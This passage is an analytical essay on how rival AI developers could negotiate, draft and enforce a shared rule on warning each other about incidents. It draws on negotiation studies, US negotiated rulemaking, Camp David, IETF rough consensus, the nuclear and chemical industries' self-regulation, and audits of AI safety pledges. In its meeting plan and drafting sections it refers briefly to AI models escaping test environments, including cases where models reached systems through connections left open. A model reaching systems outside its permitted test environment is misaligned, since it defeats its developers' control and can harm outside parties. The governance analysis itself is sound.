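Settling topics one at a time also prevents trades. Suppose getting its way on a short reporting deadline is worth 6 points to Anthropic and getting its way on the amount of technical detail is worth 2, while for OpenAI the values are 2 and 6. If they split the difference on each topic, each company gets 3 + 1, or 4. If Anthropic gets its deadline and OpenAI gets its level of detail, each gets 6. The numbers are invented, but in an experiment by Elizabeth Mannix, Leigh Thompson and Max Bazerman (1989), groups of three that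 settled issues one by one did worse overall than those that dealt with them as a package.

A reasonable compromise is for the deputies to spend the first morning on something easy but useful, take up the hardest question that afternoon, and settle nothing until they have discussed every topic. This schedule leaves them a day to deal with whatever the hard question brings up.

### Speaking time, written ideas and small groups

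Anita Woolley and colleagues (2010) gave 699 people, in groups of two to five, a range of tasks that included puzzles and bargaining. Groups in which a few people did most of the talking performed worse across the tasks, with a correlation of about −0.41. Capable groups may just divide speaking time more evenly, so this doesn't prove that equal turns cause good results. But giving each deputy three minutes in turn takes little time and makes it harder for one of them to stay silent all day.

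*Information Sharing and Team Performance* (Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch, 2009) combined 72 studies covering 4,795 groups. Groups that talked more tended to share less of what only one member knew, as the British Psychological Society points out in its summary. Groups shared more when someone structured the discussion, for example by telling members to go through all the information before deciding. They shared less when members knew different things, which is when sharing matters most.

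The best-known structured method is the nominal group technique, which Andre Delbecq and Andrew Van de Ven developed around 1970. Members first write down ideas in silence. They are a group in name only at this stage, which is why the technique is called "nominal." They then take turns reading out one idea at a time while the facilitator lists them all without debate. The group clarifies the ideas, and everyone ranks them privately.

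Van de Ven and Delbecq (1974) compared the nominal group technique with ordinary discussion and with the Delphi method, in which people answer questionnaires and never meet. They used 60 groups of seven, 20 for each method, and asked them to describe the job of a student dormitory counsellor. The nominal groups produced an average of about 33 different ideas, the Delphi groups 29 and the ordinary groups 18. In later experiments, Michael Diehl and Wolfgang Stroebe (1987) traced much of the loss in ordinary groups to people having to wait their turn to speak. Five deputies who share 15 minutes of open discussion have three minutes each, but if they write silently, each can use all 15.

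These results are about producing ideas, which a group can do without agreeing on any of them. The evidence on decisions is mixed. In *Development and testing of an intervention to improve group decision-making effectiveness*, randomly chosen groups played the top managers of a fictional film studio. Groups trained in decision-making shared more of the information that only one member had, and made better choices. But *Information sampling and group decision making*, by Greitemeyer, Brodbeck and colleagues, found that groups whose members each had to argue for one option discussed more information without deciding better. Structure helps most when the deputies are missing facts, and less when they know the facts but want different things.

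Smaller groups give each deputy more time to speak. If five deputies split into a pair and a trio for an hour, each gets 30 minutes in the pair or 20 in the trio, instead of 12 in the full group. It also seems to help to mix people who know each other with people who don't. In *Group composition and decision making*, Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale gave groups of three a murder mystery to solve. When each person held different clues, groups of three friends and groups of two friends and a stranger both did better than groups of three strangers. A deputy from SpaceXAI who has never met the others could therefore join two who already work together on the Standards Authority.

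### The record

The lawyers need minutes that list who attended and which topics they discussed. The deputies need a separate working summary of facts, options and objections, without names. The facilitator can write the summary on a screen during the discussion, so that anyone who thinks it is wrong can say so at once. Each objection stays on the screen until the person who raised it agrees that the group has answered it, so nobody has to keep repeating it.

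### Negotiated rulemaking in the United States

American regulators have used many of these steps with parties who normally face each other in court. An agency usually writes a rule, publishes it for comment and then faces lawsuits. In negotiated rulemaking, which Congress endorsed in a 1990 law, the agency first brings the affected parties together to draft the rule. A neutral convener interviews them and advises the agency whether talks could work. If so, the agency forms a committee, usually of no more than 25 people including its own representative, and a facilitator runs the meetings. The members look for a draft they can all accept. The Congressional Research Service's *Negotiated Rulemaking* describes them doing this mainly by giving ground on issues that matter less to them in return for gains on issues that matter more. The agency then publishes the draft for comment like any other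 proposed rule.

Coglianese (1997), in *Assessing Consensus*, found little sign that negotiating rules produced them faster or led to fewer lawsuits, as supporters had expected it would. Negotiated rules at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) took about 2.8 years on average, compared with about 3 years for other rules. Opponents had challenged 6 of the 12 negotiated rules in court, while only about a quarter of all EPA rules face a challenge, according to Government Executive's *Study* (1998). Coglianese argued that negotiation creates new things to fight about, such as who gets a seat and what the agreement meant, and raises expectations that the final rule disappoints.

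Twelve rules is a very small sample. If each rule had a one-in-four chance of being challenged, there would still be about a 5% chance of six or more challenges. The EPA also chose which rules to negotiate, and it may have chosen ones that were more or less likely than usual to end in court.

Philip Harter, whom FindLaw's *What Next for Negotiated Rulemaking?* describes as the principal architect of the 1990 law, objected in *Assessing the Assessors* (2000) to how Coglianese had selected and measured the cases. By Harter's count, the EPA's negotiated rules took 751 days, about a third less than usual. He also argued that most of the lawsuits were minor or arose where the agency had departed from the committee's agreement. Coglianese defended his findings in *Assessing the Advocacy of Negotiated Rulemaking* (2001). Harter had spent years promoting the method, but his point about departures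 from the agreement is serious.

A party with more political influence than the others can get an agreement changed after it is negotiated, as happened with a US rule on cleaner petrol. In August 1991, oil companies, carmakers, ethanol producers, environmental groups and state officials agreed on the rule's outline. Ethanol producers then pressed for better terms, and President Bush promised them a concession during the 1992 election campaign. In 1994 the EPA required that 30% of the oxygen added to the new petrol come from renewable sources, mainly ethanol. The oil industry sued and won in 1995.

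Laura Langbein and Cornelius Kerwin interviewed about 150 people who had taken part in eight negotiated and six conventional EPA rulemakings. Those who had negotiated reported learning more and thought better of both the process and the final rule. Freeman and Langbein conclude in *Regulatory Negotiation and the Legitimacy Benefit* that negotiation makes a rule more legitimate, meaning more acceptable to those who helped write it. Participants may like a rule partly because they spent months on it, and the interviews couldn't show whether the public was better off.

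These studies suggest that AI developers are more likely to reach a better-understood result than a quick one. They also suggest asking before the first session what each chief executive and any government host will do with a draft the deputies support. The EPA was often unwilling to promise in advance that it would use the committee's text.

### NETmundial

NETmundial was a much larger meeting, held in São Paulo on 23 and 24 April 2014 to discuss how the world should govern the internet. Brazil convened it after Edward Snowden revealed American surveillance, including spying on Brazil's president, Dilma Rousseff. More than 1,400 people from 97 countries took part in person or online.

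The organisers collected more than 180 written contributions, then published a draft about a week before the meeting. They received some 1,300 comments on it, so people came to São Paulo with objections to particular paragraphs.

The hall had four microphones, one each for governments, companies, civil society, and academics and engineers. Speakers, including ministers, queued behind the microphone for their group. The chairs took the queues in rotation, with turns of about two minutes and a place for people taking part online. This gave equal turns to groups, though not to individuals, so a government with 30 delegates couldn't take up the whole afternoon. The same rotation would stop a developer with a large delegation from dominating a meeting of five companies.

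The participants produced a non-binding statement in two days. It set out principles for governing the internet, including that people should have the same rights online as offline, and listed topics for further work. Russia and Cuba objected to it, and India withheld its support. Many civil society groups were disappointed that the statement had weak wording on mass surveillance and left out net neutrality, the principle that network operators should treat all traffic alike. Critics also complained that a small committee finished the text in the final hours while other participants could watch but not speak.

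Equal speaking time and a published draft got a diverse group to agree on a text very quickly, though a non-binding text is much easier to agree on than one with penalties. The complaints also show that fair speaking turns don't satisfy people if the important changes are made outside the meeting.

### Chief executives with a personal dispute

Almost none of this evidence comes from chief executives, and none of the studies tested a procedure on chief executives who had sued or publicly insulted each other. Most of the experiments used students who had never met and had a few euros at stake. The people in negotiated rulemaking were more like the AI companies' deputies, because they were officials, lobbyists and campaigners who represented opposed interests and had to report back to someone.

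Talking could increase cooperation much less between Musk and Altman than it did in Amsterdam. Most of the gain there came from strangers finding out whether they could trust each other, but Musk and Altman have known each other for more than a decade and have each already reached a conclusion about that. If they learned nothing new, only the effect of promises would remain, which He and colleagues put at 15 of the 56 percentage points, or about a quarter of the gain. A conversation could even reduce cooperation if it confirmed a suspicion.

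Procedure could also matter more for hostile leaders than for students, since the students had no grudge for a facilitator to work around. Nobody knows which effect is larger. Relying on deputies is safer for a first meeting because their situation is closer to that of the study participants.

### A constructed two-day meeting

In the invented example below, five deputies, each with a competition lawyer, meet to discuss warning one another when a model escapes its test environment. The facilitator has already interviewed them and circulated the list of facts.

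| Time | Item | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| **Day 1** | | |
| 9:00 | Agree rules on attribution, forbidden topics and contact with the press | Nobody has yet said anything they might regret |
| 9:30 | Correct the list of facts, three minutes per deputy in turn | Everyone speaks early, on something they know |
| 10:45 | Go through the Hugging Face attack and Anthropic's three incidents | Both companies have published their accounts, so this is a fairly easy start |
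| 12:00 | Lunch | The deputies get to know each other, under the same rules |
| 13:00 | Write in silence: what warning would have helped you, and what would stop you from sending one? | Quiet deputies and unusual ideas get an equal chance |
| 13:15 | Read out one idea each in rotation, without debate | The list is complete before anyone defends a position |
| 14:15 | In a pair and a trio: must a company report an escape that no outsider has noticed? | This is the hardest question, and there is still a day left to work on it |
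| 15:15 | Compare the two groups' answers | Differences show where the real disagreement lies |
| 16:15 | Read through the working summary and correct it | Memories already differ by the next morning |
| Evening | Each deputy calls their chief executive | Objections arrive while the others are still there |
| **Day 2** | | |
| 9:00 | Report objections from home, with reasons | A reason gives the others something to work with |
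| 9:45 | Discuss the deadline and the amount of detail together | Companies can trade one for the other |
| 11:30 | Apply the proposed rule to six invented incidents | Deputies may agree on words that they understand differently |
| 13:30 | Decide what the holder of the records may pass on | The answer depends on the morning's choices |
| 14:30 | Write privately what the company could accept, and on what conditions | The drafters get material from all five companies |
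| 15:15 | Approve the summary, one public sentence and the next date | Nobody leaves to give a separate account |

The hardest question is whether a company must report a case that the victim hasn't noticed. Such cases do occur, since two of Anthropic's victims had noticed nothing. A deputy who was ready to accept a short deadline may hesitate to accept this requirement, because the company could no longer keep quiet about these cases.

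In the exercise with six incidents, each deputy writes "report" or "don't report" for every case before anyone speaks. In one case, a model might break out of a sealed environment. In another, a model might use a connection that staff had left open by mistake. If the five deputies agree on only two cases, the definition isn't ready, even if they endorsed it an hour earlier.

On an evening call, Musk might reject in five minutes what his deputy had spent a day working out. But he might otherwise reject the finished text a month later, which would set everyone back much further.

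### When the meeting is failing

The clearest sign that a discussion is failing is an hour in which nobody learns anything. The facilitator can keep a count of new facts, changed proposals and genuine questions. In *Information pooling* (Winquist and Larson, 1998), groups of three had to work out which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. They spent more time discussing facts everyone already knew, but only the amount of discussion about facts that some members lacked affected how well they chose. If the count stays at zero, more of the same discussion is unlikely to help, so the facilitator can stop it, return to silent writing, or ask a deputy for something she agreed in her interview to share.

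Deputies who keep restating their positions may think that nobody has understood them. The facilitator can ask OpenAI's deputy to explain SpaceXAI's objection until SpaceXAI's deputy accepts the explanation. If SpaceXAI's deputy still repeats the same objection, he or she probably has no authority to change position. The facilitator can ask about this privately over coffee, and if the deputy does lack authority, the remedy is a call to the chief executive.

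A deputy who reads out a prepared paragraph about the company's commitment to safety is addressing people outside the room and expects to be quoted. Shorter turns and an agreed one-sentence public statement make such speeches less useful, but they won't stop a company that wants the publicity more than the agreement. If a deputy's remarks appear in the press during the first evening, the facilitator should ask all five the next morning whether they still want to exchange technical details. If one says no, it is better to spend the second day on incidents that are already public, or to send everyone home, than to continue when people are no longer sharing information.

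## Drafting a text and reaching a decision

Even a good meeting of deputies produces only a list of facts, options and objections, which someone then has to turn into a text that five companies will sign. If each company brings its own draft, the deputies will probably spend their time defending their drafts, so mediators often write a single draft instead.

### The single-text procedure

Simmons, in *A History of Roger Fisher's Single Negotiating Text*, credits this method to Roger Fisher, a Harvard law professor who co-wrote *Getting to Yes*. A mediator asks each side what it needs, writes a rough draft, and asks each side what is wrong with the draft. Nobody has to agree to anything yet. The mediator revises the draft to meet as many criticisms as possible and repeats the process. When no further improvement seems possible, each side must accept or refuse the whole text.

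Criticising a draft is safer than making a concession. Suppose OpenAI wants seven days to report an incident and offers to accept five. Anthropic can treat five as the new starting point and push for three. But if a mediator's draft proposes three days, OpenAI's deputy can tell the mediator that this is too short to rule out a false alarm, which explains the problem without offering anything. Neither company wrote the draft, so neither has to reject it as a rival's idea.

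### Camp David, 1978

Israel had occupied Egypt's Sinai peninsula since the 1967 war. In September 1978, President Carter brought Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, and Israel's prime minister, Menachem Begin, to Camp David, his retreat in Maryland, for 13 days. American diplomats had already spent eight months on an outline of principles. The Center for Israel Education says this gave Carter a significant advantage.

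Carter's ambassadors to Egypt and Israel, Hermann Eilts and Samuel Lewis, had advised him to bring the leaders together only socially, because Sadat had become so bitter about Begin. Carter tried direct talks anyway. On 6 September he had Sadat read out Egypt's proposal, which contained its maximum demands. Afterwards Carter told the ambassadors that the meeting had "worked beautifully", Eilts recalls in an oral history interview published by ADST. Sadat had privately given Carter three typed pages of concessions he was willing to make, but Begin hadn't seen them.

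The next morning Begin attacked the proposal, and Sadat pointed at him and blamed him for all the problems. Eilts remembered that Carter had to adjourn right away, but the Office of the Historian's *Draft Summary of Meetings*, an official chronology with notes from the participants' memoirs, shows that the leaders argued for three hours. Carter called the discussion "very, very bitter". They met again for nearly two hours that afternoon, until Sadat declared a stalemate.

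From then until the final evening, Begin and Sadat met only socially, and Carter carried proposals between them. Begin's advisers wanted a deal and tried to persuade him, while Sadat wanted one and overruled his advisers. Carter therefore worked around the resistance on both sides by dealing mostly with Sadat himself and often with Begin's ministers. In AI talks, too, a convener should find out whether the chief executive or the deputy is more willing to settle.

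At Camp David in 1978, the Americans gave the Israelis their first draft on 10 September and went through it with them until three in the morning. Carter took a revised version to Sadat later that day. The Egyptians saw it as a retreat from earlier American positions, and the Israelis had been able to change it before Egypt received it. A mediator can avoid the suspicion that one side has shaped a draft by sending each draft to every party at the same time.

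On 13 September Carter spent nearly 11 hours redrafting with one adviser from each side, Aharon Barak of Israel and Osama el-Baz of Egypt. The talks produced two documents, one on Sinai and a peace treaty, the other on the West Bank and Gaza. Eilts counted 18 drafts of the second. A member of the American team at a later summit wrote for the Carnegie Endowment that Carter's negotiating text went through more than twenty drafts.

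The Israeli settlements in Sinai nearly ended the talks. Sadat insisted that the settlers leave but was flexible about when. Begin said his right hand would fall off before he agreed to dismantle a single settlement. The solution was a text that didn't require him to agree. He promised to let Israel's parliament, the Knesset, decide in a free vote. According to the Jewish Virtual Library's *Letters Accompanying the Documents Agreed at the Camp David Meeting*, treaty negotiations would begin only if the Knesset voted to withdraw the settlers, which it did later that month.

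### How much was leverage

Carter had considerable leverage beyond the draft. He told both leaders that he was going back to Washington on Sunday and that the summit would have failed if there was no agreement by then. When Sadat decided to leave on 15 September, Carter persuaded him to stay. American officials told the Israelis that the United States was ready to supply equipment for their security. Carter and Sadat also discussed a document that the two of them could sign even if Begin refused, which would have left Begin to explain why he had turned down peace.

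In July 2000, President Clinton's talks with Israeli and Palestinian leaders at Camp David failed. The Carnegie writer contrasts Carter's control of his text with the 2000 summit, which "ran us". The New Republic's *What the World's Leading Negotiating Expert Didn't Understand About Negotiating* stresses that Clinton and Israel's prime minister, Ehud Barak, needed an agreement much more urgently than the Palestinian leader, Yasser Arafat, did. Because the 2000 summit lacked both a text the mediator controlled and urgency on both sides, and also dealt with different issues, the comparison can't show how much the single text contributed to Carter's agreement.

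The drafting probably helped the parties find a deal they could accept in 1978, while Carter's pressure made it harder to refuse. A research institute that hosts AI companies can copy the drafting but has no military equipment to offer. It could at least use a deadline the companies have already accepted, such as the White House Accord's January 2027 date for minimum controls.

### One text for more than 150 countries

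A United Nations conference that opened in 1973 used a single text to write rules for the oceans, from fishing to seabed mining. It began with many competing proposals and no common draft. In 1975 it asked the chairmen of its three main committees to write one text each. They could choose among the proposals or write something new. In 1977 the conference's leaders combined the texts and agreed to revise the result only if a proposed change had "widespread and substantial support", according to the United Nations (2014).

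Under that rule, a country that disliked a clause had to persuade others instead of refusing it. The rule also gave the chairmen great power, because they largely decided which changes to make. Five AI companies should therefore all approve the drafter in advance, and the drafter should explain in writing why they left out any proposed change.

The countries agreed not to vote on substance until a two-thirds majority had decided that every effort at consensus was exhausted. Beesley (1983), in *The Negotiating Strategy of UNCLOS III*, recalls that rival groups still counted their supporters, mainly to show that each had enough votes to block the other and that they had better negotiate. Beesley, who chaired the drafting committee, says the countries insisted on one treaty with almost no opting out because an earlier conference had produced several separate treaties and his own country, Canada,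 had ratified only the one it liked.

In April 1982, after more than eight years of negotiation, the United States asked for a vote on the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea and voted no. The treaty passed by 130 votes to 4, with 17 abstentions. The United States stayed out, and in 1994 governments changed the seabed-mining rules to meet objections from industrial countries. By late 2014 the treaty had 166 parties, but the United States was still not one of them. An 86% majority could not make a powerful country accept terms it disliked, and four AI companies would have the same difficulty getting a fifth to accept theirs.

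### Letting an AI system write the draft

In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, automated a version of the single-text procedure. People in small groups in Britain each wrote an opinion on a political question, such as whether to lower the voting age. The system wrote several possible group statements, predicted how each person would rank them, and chose the one that did best in a simulated election. People then criticised that statement, and the system revised it.

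The experiments involved 5,734 people. Participants preferred the AI's statement to one by a human mediator 56% of the time, and agreement within groups rose by about eight percentage points. The human mediators were other participants rather than professional mediators. The system used a language model from 2022, and today's models are far more capable.

Andrew Konya and colleagues (2025) tried related methods with about 138 Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders. In 2024, the participants used a process that included AI to write joint statements, and at least 84% on each side supported the final statements. They worked for peace and answered to no government, so they were probably much easier to bring together than official negotiators. There appears to be no comparable test with negotiators who can bind rival companies.

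An AI system could still produce a first draft for the deputies within minutes. Choosing the system would be a problem, since SpaceXAI would be unlikely to want OpenAI's model to summarise its objections. The facilitator could run a model that none of the five companies makes, on a computer that none of them controls, and check every draft against the deputies' written comments.

### Rough consensus

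The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) writes many of the technical standards that computers use to exchange data. Anyone can take part, so it has no fixed membership that could vote. Its working groups instead decide by rough consensus, which *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF* (Resnick, 2014, RFC 7282) explains in detail.

The chair of a group asks, "Can anyone not live with choice A?" and then for reasons. The answers separate people who would prefer something else from people who see a serious flaw. The group must answer every serious objection, either by changing the text or by explaining why the problem isn't worth fixing. If the chair judges that the group has really considered the point, the work can go ahead even if the objector isn't satisfied, though the objector can appeal.

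Rough consensus depends on whether the group has answered the objections, not on how many people are on each side. Suppose 100 engineers support a design and five warn that it will congest the network. If nobody answers the warning, there is no consensus. But if the group has answered an objection, the chair can still declare rough consensus even after the objector recruits 100 colleagues who repeat it without adding anything. This stops a large company from winning by sending more staff.

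The chair may gauge opinion by asking people to hum for or against an option. Hums can't be counted exactly, so they are harder to mistake for votes. The result should prompt discussion of the less popular option's merits or the more popular one's flaws, rather than settle the question. With only five deputies, everyone would recognise who was humming, so anonymous notes would work better.

Resnick also rejects deals in which two people drop their objections to each other's flawed proposals, because both flaws then remain. Companies can still trade preferences, such as accepting a shorter deadline in exchange for less detail. But if OpenAI believes a short deadline will cause false alarms, a concession on another point won't prevent them.

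The document partly describes an ideal. Resnick admits that many IETF practices don't match it and that an older IETF text defined rough consensus as the group's dominant view. The method also depends heavily on the chair's technical judgement, and a facilitator who calls rough consensus is doing more than running the discussion. The companies might instead appoint an independent engineer as chair and agree in advance on who would hear appeals.

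### Comparing the ways to decide

Suppose the shortest reporting deadlines that five companies would accept are 2, 3, 5, 7 and 14 days. If the decision must be unanimous, the deadline is 14 days. Three of the five would accept five days, so a majority could choose that. Under rough consensus, the company that wants 14 days has to explain why it needs them. If it needs the time to investigate, the drafter could require a short warning within three days and a full report within 14.

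| Rule | Speed | Dilution | Power to block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | Slow if anyone holds out | Greatest, since the least willing company sets the level | Any company, without giving a reason |
| Majority | Fastest | Least on paper, but companies that lose may leave | Any three of the five |
| Rough consensus | Slower than a vote, but repeating an objection can't stall it | Limited to changes that someone can justify | Any company with a serious objection that nobody has answered |

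Requiring unanimity also makes agreement less likely. If each of five companies independently has an 80% chance of accepting a draft, all five accept it about 33% of the time, while at least three do so about 94% of the time. The second figure overstates the benefit of majority voting, because a company can't be forced to sign a draft it voted against.

The companies could draft technical clauses by rough consensus, then each decide whether to sign the finished text. A deputy who objected to a clause about log files, for example, would have to give a reason and could be overruled, but the deputy's company could still refuse to sign.

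### Promises that depend on others

A company may like the finished text but refuse to sign it unless enough rivals do. Its promise is then a conditional commitment. Suppose five developers will sign a promise to warn each other about incidents on these conditions:

| Developer | Others who must sign |
|---|---|
| A | 0 |
| B | 1 |
| C | 2 |
| D | 4 |
| E | 4 |

If they announce their decisions one after another, A signs first. B then has the one other signature it needs, and C has the two it needs. D and E each need four others but see only three. The process stops at three signatures, although all five would be content if everyone signed.

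The drafter can solve this with a clause stating that the text takes effect only when all five have signed. D and E can then each sign without the risk of being bound with only three others. Once all five sign, each has four partners, which meets every condition.

Treaties often use a similar clause, taking effect only after enough countries have joined. The Law of the Sea treaty took effect in 1994, a year after the sixtieth country ratified it. Begin's promise about the Sinai settlements was also conditional, but on a vote in Israel's parliament rather than on other signatures.

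Under the all-five clause, one refusal leaves nobody bound, not even A, which would have signed alone. A better text would bind A, B and C once those three signed, and D and E once both of them had signed as well. If E refused, the first three would still warn one another.

The sequence would also continue if D needed only three others, since D would sign after C and E would then have four. A small change to the text that reassured D could therefore bring in both D and E. The convener should ask for these conditions privately, because a company that announces "everyone or nobody" may find it hard to accept fewer signatories later. Competition lawyers should also check the clause.

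Conditional signatures only solve the problem of who goes first. A company that signs could still break its promise.

### How texts fail

The two Camp David documents had very different results. A draft of the Sinai text, reproduced in the Jewish Virtual Library's *Draft Framework for a Settlement in the Sinai*, required all Israeli forces to withdraw east of a line from near El Arish to Ras Muhammad between three and nine months after the treaty was signed. Anyone could check whether they had withdrawn. The other document promised the Palestinians "autonomy", which Egypt took to mean self-determination or a step towards it, while Israel took it to mean something far more limited. Peace between Egypt and Israel lasted, but Quandt (2016), a member of Carter's team, writes that the autonomy plan "remained a dead letter".

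Better wording might not have saved that plan, because the Palestinians had not taken part in the talks and Egypt and Israel wanted different things for them. The vague wording also let Sadat sign something about the Palestinians, and without that he might have rejected the Sinai deal too. If companies need a vague statement on a question they can't settle, such as the pace of development, they can put it in a separate document so that it doesn't weaken the clauses they agree on.

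A first draft on incident warnings might read: "Developers will endeavour to share information about escapes promptly." That sentence has four faults:

| Fault | Words in the draft | Better wording |
|---|---|---|
| Vague verb | "will endeavour to share information" | "will send a written warning to the other signatories" |
| No date | "promptly" | "within 72 hours after any employee learns of it" |
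| No named person responsible | "Developers" | "Each company's head of security, whose name is in the annex" |
| Words that each side reads differently | "escapes" | "any case in which a model under test reaches a system outside its written test plan" |

The last fault is the easiest to miss. Anthropic's models used a connection that was already open, so Anthropic could sincerely believe its three incidents were not escapes, and OpenAI could sincerely accuse it of hiding them.

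To find such differences, the facilitator can repeat the exercise with invented incidents, this time asking each deputy to write down what the company would have to do, who would do it and by when. The facilitator should compare the answers before anyone announces a deal.

Carter didn't make that check on one important point. He thought Begin had agreed orally to stop building settlements in the West Bank and Gaza until a Palestinian authority was in place, and American officials told Arab governments so on Sunday night. Begin's letter arrived on Monday and offered a three-month freeze. If Carter had asked for the letter before the signing ceremony, he would have discovered the misunderstanding while Begin still needed Carter's signature.

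## Making an agreement hold between companies that distrust each other

Egypt and Israel signed their peace treaty in March 1979, and it still holds although the two governments have rarely trusted each other. The treaty limits how many troops Egypt may keep in each part of Sinai, and an international force has checked the numbers since 1982. Both countries receive substantial American aid, which a serious violation would put at risk. When they disagreed about who owned Taba, a small beach resort on the border, they took the case to arbitrators, who ruled for Egypt in 1988, and Israel returned it in 1989.

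AI developers that distrust each other would need four things: duties that an outsider can observe, an inspector, a consequence for breaking the rules, and a way to settle disputes. For example, an inspector who can read a company's incident records could check whether it met a duty to warn the other companies within 72 hours of an escape, but not whether it met a duty to "put safety first."

Better inspection reduces the penalty an agreement needs. Suppose hiding an escape saves a company $50 million in lost sales, and an inspector would discover it one time in four. The penalty then has to exceed $200 million to make hiding unprofitable. If the inspector would discover it three times in four, a penalty of about $67 million is enough.

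Inspectors also make mistakes, so someone has to check their findings before the other companies react. Suppose an inspector visits each of five companies once a month, and 2% of visits produce a false report of a violation. If any such report ended the agreement, the agreement would have about a 70% chance of collapsing within a year even if every company complied.

Two industries that tried to regulate themselves after a disaster show how much these parts matter.

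### The nuclear operators' institute

In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. By the end of the year, the American companies that ran nuclear plants had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Joseph Rees called his 1994 history *Hostages of Each Other* because another bad accident at any plant could have turned the public and the government against all the companies.

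INPO sent a team of about 15 to 20 people to each plant every year or two. Some worked for INPO and others were engineers on loan from other operators. The team spent about two weeks watching the staff at work, then wrote a confidential report. The plant's owner had to say how it would fix each problem. INPO later began grading plants from 1 (the best) to 5.

Once a year, the head of INPO showed the plants' grades to the assembled chief executives. Rees describes how uncomfortable this was for those with the lowest grades. The others had good reason to press them to improve, since an accident at the worst plant would hurt all their companies.

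Embarrassment wasn't always enough to make a company improve. INPO had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without much effect. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the government regulator, shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then told the owner's directors that management was at fault, and the company's two top executives left in 1988.

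The operators also had financial reasons to cooperate. They insured their plants through a company they owned together, which required them to belong to INPO and considered their INPO grades when it set premiums. Federal law also made every operator help pay for a very large accident at any operator's plant. From 1988, an operator's share could reach $63 million for each reactor it ran.

Emergency shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to fewer than two in the early 1990s. The regulator had also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, so the drop wasn't all INPO's doing. INPO has also missed serious problems. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the reactor's lid, which neither INPO nor the regulator had caught.

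### Responsible Care

In December 1984, gas from a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Canada's chemical producers started a programme called Responsible Care the next year, and the main American trade association made it a condition of membership in 1988. Members adopted codes on pollution, plant safety and emergency planning, then reported their own progress. The association did not send inspectors, and through the 1990s it expelled nobody for breaking the codes.

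Andrew King and Michael Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared the toxic releases of members and non-members between 1987 and 1996, weighting chemicals by toxicity. The companies that joined tended to be dirtier than similar companies, and they improved more slowly than non-members after the programme began.

Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger (2013) studied nearly 3,000 plants from 1988 to 2001. They estimated that membership in the programme raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16% compared with similar plants outside it. Over the same years, the average plant cut its pollution by about 4% a year.

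Yet in a companion study the same two economists found that membership reduced accidents by roughly two-thirds. One possible reason is that an explosion immediately costs the plant's owner a great deal, while extra pollution may save the owner money. Members may have kept only the promises that were in their own interest. If AI companies behaved the same way, an agreement without inspectors might improve their test environments but wouldn't slow them down.

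In the 2000s the American association began requiring outside certification and publishing each company's results. The auditors check that a company has a working system for managing hazards, which doesn't guarantee that its pollution falls. The association reports that members have better safety records than the industry as a whole, but it also promotes the programme. Both pollution studies end before certification began, so they can't show whether certification helped.

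### Why the results differed

| | INPO | Responsible Care before certification | Frontier AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Members** | Operators of similar reactors | More than 150 firms with very different products | Five developers of similar models |
| **Competition** | Little, since most had regional monopolies | Direct | Direct and intense |
| **Inspection** | Teams from INPO and other operators | None required | Evaluators whom each company chooses |
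| **Consequences** | Grades shown to other chief executives, insurance costs, a strict regulator | Almost none | Mainly bad publicity |

The two schemes differ in too many ways to tell which difference mattered most. Inspection was probably essential, because without it INPO would have had no grades to show. The Peach Bottom case suggests the regulator was essential too, at least for the most stubborn operator.

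The hardest part for AI companies to copy is the lack of competition between power companies, which let an engineer from one inspect another's reactor without learning anything that would take away its customers. An OpenAI engineer inspecting Anthropic would learn things that would help OpenAI take Anthropic's customers, so AI companies need outside evaluators instead.

Showing the grades to five hostile chief executives could also backfire. If SpaceXAI came last, Musk might attack the evaluator in public, or a rival might leak the result to SpaceXAI's customers. The evaluator could instead send each company's grade only to that company's board, since the White House Accord already requires a board committee to receive audit reports.

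Each company could deposit money with an independent body and lose some of it for a proven violation. A joint refusal to do business with the violator would be legally riskier, because competition law may treat it as an illegal boycott. Liability for accidents also gives companies a reason to be careful, whatever their rivals do. Amodei wants companies to remain liable for harm caused by a lack of reasonable care even if they have obeyed AI safety laws, according to a passage quoted by the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

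### How far AI companies kept earlier pledges

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary safety commitments to the White House. Nine others had joined by July 2024. As with early Responsible Care, nobody was responsible for checking whether the companies kept their commitments.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had asked outsiders to look for faults in its models. They used only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored all 16 companies and agreed on 76% of the answers, and the whole team settled the rest.

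The average score was 53%, and some of the points were easy to get. Every company reported what its models could do, which also helps sell the models. Companies that made no audio or images automatically passed most of the questions about watermarking them.

The companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could use to run it. Eleven of the 16 scored zero. The paper gives the average for this commitment as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another, but only 17% can be right. There were three questions and no company passed all of them, so the other five companies earned at most two points each, and the average can't be above 21%.

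A company may score zero only because it said nothing in public, perhaps for security reasons. And one that earns a point might have acted the same way without the pledge.

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, companies promised to publish frameworks explaining how they would manage severe risks. Twelve had done so when Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded the frameworks, but six others, including Mistral, had not. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* used 65 weighted criteria based on practice in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. The median score was 18%. A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%.

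| Developer | White House pledges: share of 30 questions passed | Seoul frameworks: score on 65 criteria |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% |
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% |
| Google | 77% | 20% |
| Meta | 67% | 21% |
| xAI | Did not sign | 16% |

The White House column measures how much evidence each company published that it had done what it promised, while the Seoul column measures how much each company promised in its framework and how clearly. A developer that wrote a detailed framework and ignored it would still score well in the Seoul column.

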